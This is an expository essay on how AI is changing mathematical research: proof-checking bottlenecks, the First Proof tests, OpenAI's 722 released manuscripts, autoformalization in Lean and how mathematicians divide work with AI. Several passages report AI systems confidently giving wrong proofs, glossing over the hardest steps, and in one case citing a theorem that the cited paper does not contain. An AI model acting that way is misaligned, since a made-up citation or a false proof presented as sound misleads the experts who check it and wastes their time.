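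It fits less well if the quality stays at 2% and the limit is the expert's time. With a filter that lets through half of the unsound strategies, about 20 strategies are enough to fill the expert's week. Halving the share let through to 25% nearly doubles the useful amount of automation, to 38 strategies, but halving it from 5% to 2.5% raises that amount only from 145 to 225. Even a perfect filter allows no more than 500, because 500 strategies contain ten sound ones, which fill the expert's week.

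So "roughly proportionate" is a fair description while most of what the expert reads is unsound. Once most of it is sound, a stricter filter helps less and less, and the team needs more experts. The team would reach that point sooner with better AI. If 20% of AI's strategies were sound, 42 of them would take up the expert's whole week, though the expert would find about eight sound ones instead of three.

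The rule also doesn't account for good strategies that a filter rejects. If the filter in the example rejected half of the sound ones, the share of sound strategies among those that passed would fall from 29% to 17%. Unusual strategies might be the easiest to reject by mistake, and they could also be the most valuable.

### How well AI filters work

Experiments have mostly tested AI filters on finished proofs and papers, where a mistake is easier to define than in a strategy. Even there, the filters perform much worse than the hypothetical one.

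In *SnapJudge* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored the severity of the worst mistake in each of 30 proofs. Seventeen came from withdrawn conference papers in which reviewers had pointed out a flaw, and reviewers had described the other 13 as correct. A flawed proof got a worse score than a correct one 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The invented filter would score at least 95% on this measure. The sample is small, but a score like this is more useful for deciding which proofs to read first than which to discard.

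*K2-Horizon* (2026) reports a larger test, in which 11 models looked for 717 known issues in 200 papers. The best model, GPT-6 Astra, found every issue in only 92 papers. Using several models helps, but the 11 together still missed 72 issues, or 10%. If their misses had been unrelated, they would together have missed less than 1%, even if each had found only 35% of the issues. The models evidently tend to overlook the same issues, so checking a paper with a second model helps less than one might expect.

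*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes how GPT-6 Pro drafted a proof of a conjecture by the mathematician Joel Kamnitzer, and an AI checking system called OSVerify found a major error in it. GPT-6 Pro repaired the proof, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and Codex, also from OpenAI, found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that broke the proof. It also found a significant mistake in each of 11 preprints that OpenAI had already reviewed internally, although the main conclusions survived correction. These cases show that a different checker can catch errors that others miss, but they don't measure how often OSVerify itself misses errors.

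### First Proof: from a bottleneck to a refereed test

Tao's example of a verification bottleneck was the first round of First Proof. In February, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published *First Proof*, which posed ten questions from their own research. They kept their answers encrypted for about a week while the public tried the questions with AI. Their rules required all the mathematical ideas to come from AI, but they did not enforce the rules or grade the results.

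In the organizers' own trial, AI models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two were correct, according to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*. OpenAI thought at least six of its own attempts were probably correct, but mathematicians soon found possible gaps in at least one of them. For some problems, OpenAI used human judgment to pick the best of a few attempts, and it acknowledged in *First Proof submissions* that the process was not properly controlled. Tao said some of the proofs people generated were terrible and some quite good, but nobody had an effective way to assess how novel and interesting each one was.

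The organizers therefore built the checking into the second round. They chose ten problems with unpublished human proofs of at most eight pages. They ran four AI systems themselves from 28 May to 1 June 2026, allowing each 24 hours and no human help. Thirty experts refereed the 39 solutions, two or three to each, without knowing which system had written which. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Referees could not fail a correct and comprehensible solution for being badly written.

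Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one of the four systems. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that this is a combined result, not the score of any one system. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, for example, passed on five problems. In total, the editors passed 17 solutions, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19, so an expert who picked a solution at random was slightly more likely to get a rejected one than a passing one.

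The bad solutions were not always easy to spot. The referees noticed that AI solutions tended to treat routine steps meticulously and gloss over the hardest ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro based its proof of one result on an almost identical theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by the mathematician who had set the problem. That paper contains no such theorem. Another solution misquoted a result, an error the editors thought a non-expert would struggle to find.

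The round also gives a rough idea of how much expert time checking takes. Thirty referees met for two days, or about a day and a half per solution. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro produced its ten solutions for $117 in total. Conditions were favorable for the referees because every problem already had a short human proof.

In the third round, in October, the organizers gave negative scores for wrong answers, to encourage AI systems to stay silent when they had no good answer. This scoring accounts for the time people spend reading bad proofs and relies on AI systems to screen their own answers. Anthropic's system, Siege, left some problems unanswered, according to First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026).

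First Proof (2026) reported that the best system, ProofCouncil, solved nine of the ten problems for $1,888, and that GPT-6 Astra alone solved seven for $36. A system built on Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, made major errors in every solution and cost about $2,000. The problems and scoring differed from the second round's, so the results are not strictly comparable. Still, an expert reading ProofCouncil's unfiltered solutions would find nearly all of them sound. That weakens one part of Tao's worry, that good output will be lost among the bad, but it does not reduce the amount of reading, since the third round again needed 30 experts.

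### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts without arranging referees in advance. It had given an unreleased model about 4,000 problems, and the manuscripts contain solutions or progress on 372 of them. The average result took computing power equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At First Proof's pace of a day and a half each, refereeing all 722 would take one expert more than four working years. That is probably an underestimate, because First Proof limited solutions to 12 pages in its second round, and one of OpenAI's manuscripts is 199 pages long.

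Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues found that about 42% of the results came with a complete formal proof checked in Lean. But nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

The rest depended on ordinary checking, and OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript, and the other two had used a construction from it. OpenAI also corrected proofs, claims, assumptions and a citation in 14 others, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The company said it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.

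The withdrawal rate of 0.4% (three of 722 manuscripts) doesn't measure how many are wrong, because experts had not read most of them. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most to be correct or fixable, and some to contain errors that might be serious. The withdrawals also show how an unchecked result can undermine others that rely on it. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, the question of whether an algorithm can determine which equations have solutions, relied on two other new results from the same release.

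Experts also had to work out what was worth reading. Kevin Buzzard went through 30 manuscripts related to his specialty and found seven relevant, only one of them formally verified. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, a mathematician at the University of Connecticut, found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University said he would probably have deleted some of the texts if a stranger had emailed them to him, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data rather than polished papers.

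Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thought OpenAI should have first announced the manuscripts that had Lean proofs. Waiting for Lean would have served as the filter from the invented example, except that it stops nearly every unsound proof but also holds back correct proofs that nobody has formalized yet.

### A conference that changed its rules

The 2027 program committee of STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, introduced experimental rules to protect its reviewers. The committee wrote that AI had made it much easier to produce papers on important problems without understanding them. The rules limit authors to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining each paper. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

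In November 2026 the public list had 1,665 submissions, compared with about 800 for the two previous editions. That count alone isn't enough to tell how many papers AI wrote or how many are sound. The rules make submitting harder for someone who cannot explain the paper and put that person's reputation at risk. This should keep some bad papers from reaching reviewers, but the rules don't test whether a paper is correct.

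### Five stages that can each clog

In August 2026, Tao extended the argument from checking to everything that happens to a result afterward. He argued that mathematicians really want a result to pass through five stages, even if they may say their goal is to solve problems. Someone solves the problem, verifies the solution and communicates it clearly. The community then digests and accepts it. Finally, mathematicians work it into the standard theory taught in textbooks.

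A result has to pass through the stages in order, so the slowest one limits how much new mathematics reaches the textbooks. If one stage speeds up, results pile up at the next. Tao called this "proof indigestion" and described a change from proof scarcity to proof abundance. Journals, prizes and hiring all date from a time when a correct new proof was rare enough to deserve an expert's attention.

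Tao wrote that the Erdős problems website already had dozens of AI-generated submissions, many of them probably correct. For a substantial number, no expert had volunteered to check and vouch for the proof, and several submitters had said they weren't qualified to do so themselves. These proofs were waiting because nobody had found the time to check them, and a more accurate AI system would not change that by itself.

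Tao thought AI could help journals by flagging submissions with inadequate verification, missing credit or incoherent writing, much as software now flags plagiarism. But he did not think it could replace referees, who are unpaid and get little credit for their work. He also pointed out that AI depends on the last stage, because the models learned from theories that mathematicians had spent centuries tidying up.

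A backlog of untested strategies does more harm than a backlog of formally verified theorems, provided the theorems are stated correctly. The few good strategies are hard to find among the rest, and anyone who looks for them wastes time on bad ones. Even if nobody understands the proofs, people can still search for the theorems and use them, as they already do with lemmas in a large Lean project.

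### Does autoformalization remove the bottleneck?

An optimist could reply that AI will speed up checking as well as proving, through autoformalization, in which AI translates proofs into a language such as Lean. If autoformalization is fast enough, Tao's condition will no longer be a constraint.

Checking has largely caught up for the logical steps. In June 2026, Tao posted that AI was finishing almost every formalization task in a UCLA-based number theory project within hours. A few weeks earlier, skilled volunteers had needed weeks to claim and complete such tasks, according to *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* (2026). According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*, OpenAI said its model took about 88 hours to develop a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem and 17 hours to formalize and verify it.

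Autoformalization also makes it easier to try every strategy instead of asking an expert which look promising, if each attempt is cheap. GPT-6 Astra's ten attempts in First Proof cost $3.60 each on average. At that price, trying all 200 strategies in the invented example would cost $720. Trying 200 strategies on a harder problem could cost up to $60,000, at the $300 limit that Adamczewski and Bloom set for each attempt on an open Erdős problem. Even then, a sound strategy might fail because the model executed it badly.

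People must still check whether the formal statement means what it should. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, argue that automated proof checking shifts the burden to this task. A referee who reads a proof line by line usually notices if the theorem itself is odd. When Lean checks the proof instead, someone has to examine the statement separately, and few people know both the subject and the formal language well enough to do so.

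The Lean proofs of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August came to 20.6 megabytes, and the statements to only 55.6 kilobytes. Lean checks the proofs, so people had to read only the statements, about 0.3% of the code. But the statements included 218 definitions written for these results, and a reader has to check each one against its usual meaning. OpenAI's records list the code as reviewed by AI agents.

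One of the ten results was a counterexample to Alain Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about when a group can be recovered from an algebra built from it. A critic soon claimed that the groups in the proof did not meet one of the conjecture's conditions. An OpenAI mathematician disagreed, and others found an apparent error in the critique, which itself seemed to be machine-written. The formal statement was only 223 lines long, but after four weeks Kallel and El Louadi found no public sign that a qualified specialist had read it and settled what it meant. They contrast this with the unit distance result in May, which mathematicians rewrote in human terms and published the same day.

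Two cases from one company are not enough to show that machine-checked results generally end in disputes. Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no tool can take over the reading of statements, even in principle. To compare a formal statement with an informal question by formal rules, someone would first have to formalize the question, and that version would need checking too. Lean can therefore never certify the match, but an LLM can still help by comparing the formal statement with ordinary prose, though it can make mistakes, as a person can.

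There is some evidence that AI can help with the checking. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes 50 theorems from a leading journal, whose statements people had translated into Lean and reviewed by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. They also found that seven other theorems were false as originally stated because the paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. People confirmed the findings and made the corrections. By October, one AI system had produced formal proofs of 40 of the 50 theorems.

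These audits suggest that careful people get formal statements wrong quite often, and that AI can help experts read them faster and more reliably. So the effort of reading statements is less fixed than Kallel and El Louadi assume. But the experts still had to decide whether each objection was right, and they had a published paper to compare the statement with. A new conjecture or definition from AI has no published original to check it against. Someone has to decide whether it is worth having, and faster translation into Lean does not help with that decision.

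## Does AI make mathematicians specialize, or let one person do everything?

By December 2026, AI had mostly reduced the number of people needed to produce or formalize a proof. People specialized more in the work around the proof, such as deciding exactly what a computer should prove and explaining the result afterward. The evidence comes from a few prominent projects, which divided their work in very different ways.

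### Two predictions

Tao expects AI to fill gaps in a team so that each member can concentrate on the tasks they are good at. He had pictured large groups for years, and Quanta Magazine reported his prediction that mathematicians might one day work on projects with hundreds of other people. In 2024 he told Scientific American that he could imagine 20 people and "a bunch of AIs" each proving little pieces of a big theorem, though he thought this was many years away.

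The same ability could instead let one person do everything. If AI can supply whatever skill a team of five lacks, it may also be able to do so for one person. A mathematician who is good at finding problems but slow at calculation would then no longer need a colleague who calculates well.

If Tao is right, some projects should have people who mainly verify or explain while others do the rest. If the opposite prediction is right, more and more projects should consist of one or two people directing AI through all six tasks. Team size alone can't distinguish between these predictions, since ten people who all do the same job are not specialized by task.

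### The cost of working together

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market limited the division of labor. A village doesn't buy enough pins to employ someone who only sharpens points. Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy (1992), in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge*, argued that the cost of coordinating specialists often limits it more. In their model, adding a team member raises output per person by letting everyone concentrate on a narrower range of tasks, but it also makes the team harder to coordinate. The team is the best size when the gain from one more specialist equals the extra cost of coordination.

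AI can change both sides of this balance. Suppose a mathematician would need ten days to check a proof, but could instead spend three days explaining it to a specialist who could check it in two. Handing it over would take five days of work instead of ten. If AI lets the mathematician check the proof alone in four days, handing it over is no longer worthwhile. But if a precise formal statement cuts the explaining to half a day, handing it over takes only two and a half days and is worthwhile again. The theory therefore allows either outcome, depending on whether AI does more to replace specialists' skills or to make those skills easier to call on.

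*The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2025) describes an experiment comparing individuals using AI with teams at Procter & Gamble, a maker of household goods. In a one-day workshop, 776 employees developed product ideas. The researchers randomly assigned them to work alone or in pairs, with or without an AI assistant based on GPT-4. Each pair combined someone from research and development with someone from the commercial side. Experts then rated the proposals.

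Compared with people working alone without AI, pairs without AI scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, individuals with AI 0.37 higher, and pairs with AI 0.39 higher. One person with AI did about as well as a pair without it. Adding a colleague barely raised the average score of someone who already had AI, but pairs with AI were the most likely to produce a proposal in the top 10%. AI also reduced the difference between researchers, who tended to propose technical ideas, and their commercial colleagues, who tended to propose market-oriented ones.

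These results favor the one-person prediction, but they apply only loosely to mathematics. Nobody in the workshop had to show that an idea would work, whereas one mistake can ruin a proof that took months. The pairs combined two kinds of knowledge, which is closer to specialization by field than by task. If mathematicians care more about a few exceptional results than about the average, the top 10% matters more than the mean.

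### A team formalizes the Poincaré conjecture

In September 2026, a group in Beijing came close to the kind of team Tao had described. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval et al., 2026) describes how the group translated one of the best-known proofs of this century into Lean.

On the surface of a ball, you can shrink any loop to a point without lifting it off, but on a doughnut, a loop that goes through the hole gets stuck. The Poincaré conjecture is that if a three-dimensional space is finite in size, has no edges, and allows every loop to shrink to a point, it must be a stretched or bent version of the three-dimensional sphere. Grigori Perelman proved this in 2002 and 2003 using Ricci flow, which smooths out a curved space somewhat as heat spreads through a metal plate. Since the proof already existed, the team only had to divide up the work of formalizing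 it.

Their first attempt went slowly. Three AI engineers with mathematical training began in May, working with a group of mathematicians. They asked AI to formalize large parts of the background theory, often a whole chapter at a time, and produced about 500,000 lines of Lean. The mathematicians reviewed the code only after AI had written it, too late to influence its approach.

In September the team restarted the main formalization, organizing it around 90 milestones, or intermediate results in the proof. They wrote each milestone's definitions and exact Lean statement before assigning its proof, so several groups of AI agents could work in parallel without producing incompatible versions of the same result. The team finished in slightly more than two weeks. They spent about $20,000 on AI subscriptions and $5,000 on servers, not counting salaries.

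The mathematicians chose the route through the proof, reviewed the statements and supplied missing arguments. Engineers and Lean experts judged how much groundwork each milestone needed, and the engineers also assigned the tasks and watched for stuck agents. Among the AI models, GPT-6 Astra wrote most of the proofs, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 mainly checked statements against the sources and diagnosed problems.

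The mathematicians often contributed small pieces of advice that affected a lot of later work. One milestone involved comparing two loops that form the edges of a ring-shaped surface. The reviewers saw that such a surface might not exist, even if both loops wound around a circle the same number of times, so they required later steps to supply one. In another case, the agents were stuck because the theorem they wanted to apply covered only complete spaces, and the argument needed a local version. A mathematician identified the missing step and pointed to sources for it, which gave the agents a list of tasks.

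This is the strongest case for Tao's prediction. The paper has nine authors, who thank three other experts for mathematical advice and four for reviewing statements. None of these people had to read every line of Lean, and the reviewers could judge a statement without following its proof. Zhang and colleagues credit the milestones for much of the speed, but AI models also improved between May and September, and the team had learned from its first attempt. The team expects future models to do more of the mathematical preparation.

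### Fermat's Last Theorem without human mathematicians' help

A month earlier, Anthropic had used its AI system, Claude, to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents worked for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times the size of Mathlib. Tianyi Peng, an Anthropic researcher, occasionally told them what to prioritize. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics during the run, and the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem.

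The agents divided the labor among themselves. They wrote the intermediate statements, checked one another's and proved 29,511 in all. Other agents usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone started on a proof, which caught several false ones early. On the third day, one agent found that another had wrongly assumed a limit on the denominators in certain series. The second agent checked the objection, agreed and gave up its planned proof.

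Coordination was difficult for the agents too. In the first attempts, they lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The run succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me, a platform that recorded which statements depended on which and let agents search for results others had already proved. Better organization allowed a larger team, as Becker and Murphy's model predicts, although the added members were AI agents rather than people.

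This doesn't show that the Beijing team used more people than it needed, because Anthropic started with more material. Its agents adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, including the one Kevin Buzzard leads at Imperial College London. Mathlib already had a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its own one-line version matched. The Beijing team had to build much of the necessary geometry first.

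Anthropic acknowledges that most of the code is not in a form Mathlib would accept, and Zhang and colleagues point out that the company does not maintain it. Anyone who wants to reuse the proof's components may have to reorganize them first. The Beijing team plans to reorganize its own code into a library for other projects.

### A platform for crowds

DAPLab (2026), a research lab at Columbia University, credits Peng and Shuze Chen with building Prove2Me together with Henry Yuen and Kunal Marwaha. *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's aim as internet-scale mathematical collaboration. Anyone with an AI agent can contribute, even without knowing Lean or the mathematics involved.

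The person who proposes a project on the platform is its captain. The captain's agent drafts Lean versions of the main theorem, its definitions and the milestones. A second agent, which has the Lean code but not the original source, translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics. The captain compares these translations with the source and must confirm each statement individually. The platform then publishes the statements, and nobody can change them afterwards. A moderator reviews the project before it goes live.

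Other people's agents can then supply the proofs. An agent may base its proof on lemmas that nobody has proved yet, and each becomes a new task. Because the statements are fixed, whoever takes on a lemma doesn't have to download or compile the rest of the project. In one project, an agent proposed a lemma that another agent disproved. The first agent then added the missing condition, and the corrected lemma completed that part of the proof.

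This is an unusually pure form of specialization by task. The captain decides what to prove and checks its meaning, and the contributors handle the proofs. But a contributor who understands neither Lean nor the mathematics is not much of a specialist, and may mainly be supplying an AI subscription.

So far, the projects haven't needed many people either. Chen and colleagues list four completed between mid-June and the end of July 2026. Their cost estimates, which assume $200 a month per person, imply that each project had one to three human contributors. Two people with six agents formalized a textbook on bandit algorithms, which are methods for making choices under uncertainty, in 13 days and 151,000 lines. One person with four agents produced 17,000 lines from a textbook on optimization in a week. Anthropic's researchers formalized Vinogradov's theorem, that every sufficiently large odd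 number is the sum of three primes, in three days using only three personal subscriptions.

More than fifty people contributed to the Equational Theories Project, but unlike these projects, it tackled a new question. Prove2Me has made it easier for strangers to divide the work of a proof, but it has also reduced that work enough for one or two people to manage.

### Tao's number theory network

Tao's own project shows how quickly the human part of such a collaboration can change. He launched it in 2025 and described it in his May 2026 slides, *The integrated explicit analytic number theory network* (Tao, 2026). The project aims to combine many papers about prime numbers into a "living spreadsheet" in Lean, so that improving one result would automatically improve the results that depend on it.

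For example, if you add up the natural logarithms of all the primes up to a large number x, the total is close to x. One paper shows that the error is at most 0.00006% of x once x is at least e³⁰, or about 10.7 trillion. Other researchers use bounds like this to prove further results. IPAM's *Integrated Explicit Analytic Number Theory network* warns that the bounds are fragile, because a single arithmetic error can affect all later bounds. The bounds are also easy to pass from one researcher to another, like the numbers in Polymath8.

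Dozens of people have contributed, including three students whom Tao co-supervises. In *Experimental refactoring of LCM.lean*, a forum post from January, Tao (2026) distinguished a public side, on which volunteers formalize results, from a small internal group at UCLA that was building the links between different kinds of bound. By May, the students had AI-assisted tools that could use known bounds on one quantity to produce bounds on another by adapting existing proofs. This took several hours of computing and worked best when the numbers had changed only slightly.

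The project included many published results whose proofs nobody had formalized yet, and people also had to watch for mistakes because contributors had sometimes translated the statements incorrectly. If such a statement was false, AI could use it to prove anything. Human reviewers usually noticed at once because the proof was suspiciously easy. In a few cases, they noticed only when AI also easily proved later results that should have been difficult.

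By June, AI was completing tasks in hours that had taken volunteers weeks. Those volunteers had needed to know both number theory and Lean, a rare combination. *When Terence Tao Says AI Crossed the Critical Threshold of Math Formalization* reports that AI's proofs were hundreds of lines longer than human ones, with redundant code and poorly chosen levels of abstraction. Reading and organizing them became the bottleneck. The project still needed people to plan it, build its tools and tidy up the results, but it needed specialists in writing Lean proofs much less.

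### How people use AI when they can choose

Tao and the Beijing team set up their projects to divide the work. In *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows*, Collins, Frieder and colleagues (2026) instead studied how individuals chose to use AI. In late 2025 they surveyed 31 mathematics students and researchers, 27 of whom gave usable answers about the role they wanted AI to have. Nineteen wanted to automate core parts of formalization, but only 11 mentioned using AI to discover proofs. Eighteen wanted to keep creative or strategic control, and four never wanted to use AI.

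The researchers also asked seven people to formalize the statements and proofs of six problems each, starting from proofs written in ordinary mathematics. Each participant did three problems with any tools they liked and three without. With AI tools, they were 30 percentage points more likely to get a problem right, with a 95% confidence interval of 10 to 50 points. The researchers found no significant effect on the time taken, but the sample was too small to rule out a large one.

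Five of the seven did most of the formalizing themselves and used AI for small jobs, such as completing a line of code or finding a lemma. Another combined several tools in a more complicated way. The seventh left nearly everything to AI, but it didn't make up for their limited experience of both Lean and mathematics, and they got only one problem right.

Most of these people wanted to give up the mechanical work and keep the decisions. A mathematician can do that alone with AI. But the study did not compare individuals with teams, and it took place before many people used AI agents that could work through a long project by themselves. The participant who relied on AI might do much better now.

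### One mathematician and the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found the proof with Claude, and says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

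A single mathematician and an AI system settled a problem that others had failed to solve for more than 150 years, without needing one specialist to find the strategy and another to carry it out. This is the most striking evidence for the prediction that AI will let one person do everything.

Other people took part in the checking. The proof consisted of 17 million lines of Lean, far too many for anyone to read. In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities report that they certified it the next day after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician outside Anthropic, also confirmed by computer both the result and a 76,000-line version that appeared on 25 November. None of the checkers had to join Alpöge's team or learn the whole argument first. Formal verification had made the proof easy to hand over, so the work was still divided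 between the person who produced the proof and the people who checked it.

Alpöge works for the company that makes Claude and relied on the many people who had built the model and the software for checking its work. A university mathematician with one subscription might not have managed the same thing.

Two months earlier, Alpöge had been part of another very small team. Guillen (2026), in *Happy, those able to know the causes of things*, recounts that Tristan Buckmaster announced a result by himself and Alpöge on the Euler equations, which describe frictionless fluid flow. They had found that a solution can break down in finite time when an outside force acts on the fluid. The next day, OpenAI announced its similar Navier–Stokes result, which covers fluids with friction. Important results in this area evidently no longer require a large team, though we can't tell from the names alone how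 Buckmaster and Alpöge divided their work.

### Is verifying and simplifying a specialty?

Three days after the Riemann announcement, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees. Given a group of towns and the cost of each possible cable link between them, a minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects them all. The algorithm finds one in time proportional to the size of the network, without making random choices. For decades, researchers had not known whether this was possible.

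In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson quoted their account. They said the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They had used GPT-6.2 Astra, and their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify its work.

On Tao's list, that means AI generated and executed the strategy, while the three people mainly verified and communicated the result. The problem was already well known. This looks a lot like specialization by task. In one way it fits Tao's description better than the Poincaré project does, because AI supplied the technical ideas and people did the rest.

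But the work was divided between people and a machine, not among the people. Nothing in their description suggests that one of the three only checked while another only explained. They were also experts in theoretical computer science and presumably needed that training to judge and simplify the argument. Doing two of the six tasks for one paper does not make someone a specialist in them.

This work could become a specialty if people did it for one AI result after another. Wouter van Doorn, who simplifies AI proofs of Erdős problems in his spare time, is closer to this than the three computer scientists. Clear evidence for Tao's argument would be someone who regularly verifies or explains results that others produced with AI, and who rarely looks for new proofs.

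### Orchestrators and marketplaces

During the March conversation, Donovan asked Tao whether human teams were just a step toward mathematicians collaborating only with AI agents, which would gradually come to dominate. Tao answered "yes and no", according to OpenAI's transcript. He thought today's kind of mathematics might slowly move in that direction, but that there could be new kinds nobody can yet imagine. He also said some problems will always be out of reach, because there is no limit to how hard mathematical problems can be. He expected the best results to keep coming from a combination of people and AI, though the combination might change.

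This answer is compatible with the one-person prediction. Tao thought people would remain necessary, but one person working with many agents is also a combination of people and AI.

Chen described something like this later in the conversation. He said the strongest research scientists at AI companies were becoming orchestrators who pursued many ideas in parallel and had models carry out the experiments. He hoped mathematicians would soon be able to explore a broad set of strategies in the same way, with very little hand-holding. An orchestrator specializes in choosing problems and strategies but doesn't need human colleagues for the other tasks.

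Tao hoped that in the following year mathematicians would publish sets of problems for anyone to solve, an arrangement closer to a marketplace than a team. If n people pose problems and n people solve them, there are n² possible pairings, so 50 of each would make 2,500. People could then specialize in posing, solving or checking without meeting. First Proof already works roughly like this, with separate problem-setters and referees.

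Both predictions can be true in a marketplace, where one person with AI could produce a whole solution while others specialize in finding questions and checking results.

### Which prediction do the cases favor?

The table compares the six main cases.

| Case | People involved | What they mainly did | What AI mainly did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poincaré formalization | Nine authors and seven other experts | Designed milestones, reviewed statements, repaired arguments | Wrote the Lean proofs |
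| Fermat formalization | A small team at Anthropic | Set the goal and occasionally the priorities | Stated, checked and proved the intermediate results |
| Four Prove2Me projects | One to three contributors each | Chose the goals and confirmed the main statements | Drafted the statements and proved them |
| Number theory network | Dozens | Planned the project, wrote many of the earlier proofs, reviewed results | Completed most new formalization tasks by June 2026 |
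| Riemann hypothesis | One mathematician, then outside checkers | Guided the approach; others confirmed the proof | Overtook Alpöge in the later stages of the proof |
| Minimum spanning trees | Three computer scientists | Verified, simplified and clarified | Generated the main ideas |

These cases favor the prediction that one person could do everything needed to produce a proof. Neither of the new results needed a large team, and a few people with AI completed formalizations that would until recently have taken a community of volunteers. The two projects with the most people, on the Poincaré conjecture and the number theory network, began before AI could do most of the formalizing.

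Tao's prediction fits the work around the proof better. The Beijing mathematicians specialized in designing and reviewing statements, and outside checkers confirmed the Riemann proof. This was specialization by task, but the clearest examples lasted only for one project. AI also took over most of the technical work, rather than only filling occasional gaps.

Mathematicians may have a reason to keep working in teams even when one person can produce a proof. López-Corona argues that people participate meaningfully only if they can reconstruct the decisive reasoning, challenge it and stop its release. A group can share this competence among its members. If a machine-made proof draws on several fields, one person may be able to generate it but not to answer for all of it. This argument is about how mathematicians should work, and López-Corona doesn't predict that they will work this way.

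The cases are a very selective sample. Companies publicize dramatic runs by their own models, and two of the six cases come from Anthropic. Most accounts of who did what come from the participants. Failed projects are less likely to appear in papers or announcements, so it is hard to know whether lone mathematicians with AI fail more often than teams.

Famous problems are also unusually easy to work on alone, because mathematicians already agree that they matter, the literature is extensive, and experts are quick to check proposed solutions. A mathematician who uses AI to prove an obscure lemma may have to persuade someone to read the proof, and may need a collaborator for that reason alone. AI's effect on ordinary research would be easier to judge if papers routinely recorded which of the six tasks each author did and which they left to AI.

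## What would mathematicians gain and lose by specializing in one task?

Specialization would let more people contribute to research and spend their time on what they do best. But mathematicians who do only one task would miss what they could learn from doing several, and their profession rewards some tasks far more than others. Few people have specialized long enough to show how serious these problems are, so much of the debate rests on personal experience and prediction.

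### What people hope to gain

Larger projects are the gain with the best evidence, which comes mainly from the Equational Theories Project. In the March conversation, Tao said that giving tedious work to AI also allows projects far larger than mathematicians used to consider. However, projects can grow without larger teams, as happened in the recent formalizations by one or two people using AI, so this gain doesn't depend entirely on people specializing.

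Amateurs have already benefited. According to OpenAI's transcript, Tao said that amateurs had solved many Erdős problems in the same period as AI, sometimes without using it, and he thought the same ways of working helped both. Someone without a university post, much like an AI system, needs a clearly stated problem and a reliable way to check the answer. In *Shaping the Future of Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Commelin, Jamnik and colleagues (2026) also credit libraries of formal proofs with bringing in many people who are not professional mathematicians. But Kevin Barreto and Liam Price had to find mathematicians to check their Erdős solutions, so amateurs who only generate proofs also create work for experts.

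Some people are much better at one task than at the others, or enjoy it more. In *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026), David Bessis gives an example from his career as a mathematician. He considers a pair of definitions his most creative work. They led to a theorem that was easy to prove, but the groundwork would have taken hundreds of pages of routine detail, and he never submitted the paper to a journal. A partner who liked such detail, or an AI system, might have finished it. This is only one case, but specialization could reduce this kind of waste.

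The hope that junior researchers could lead more projects rests mostly on predictions. Collas writes that a doctoral student can now test an idea in a few afternoons instead of several months, and loses almost nothing by asking the wrong question. Bessis expects young mathematicians to use AI to explore whole new areas, much as musicians used samplers and sequencers. But one of the specialists Klowden and Tao imagine uses AI to prove results under a senior colleague's direction. That job would leave a junior researcher little room to lead.

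### The hike to the waterfall

Tao worried most about losing benefits that nobody had thought to list. During the March conversation, Donovan recalled Tao's comparison between taking a helicopter and taking the scenic route, and Tao developed it. If you hike to see a waterfall on a mountain, you may also spot wildlife, glimpse an even nicer place to visit another day, and talk to other hikers. If you go by helicopter, you can take the same photograph, but you miss the rest. When everyone had to hike, nobody needed to work out which parts of the trip they valued.

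In discussing division of labor, Tao said that AI lets people separate things that used to go together, which is more efficient, but that vague goals then stop working. In the past, anyone who pursued one goal also reached related ones. Someone who asks AI for a proof may have wanted people to struggle with the problem, find examples, connect it to the literature and share their partial results.

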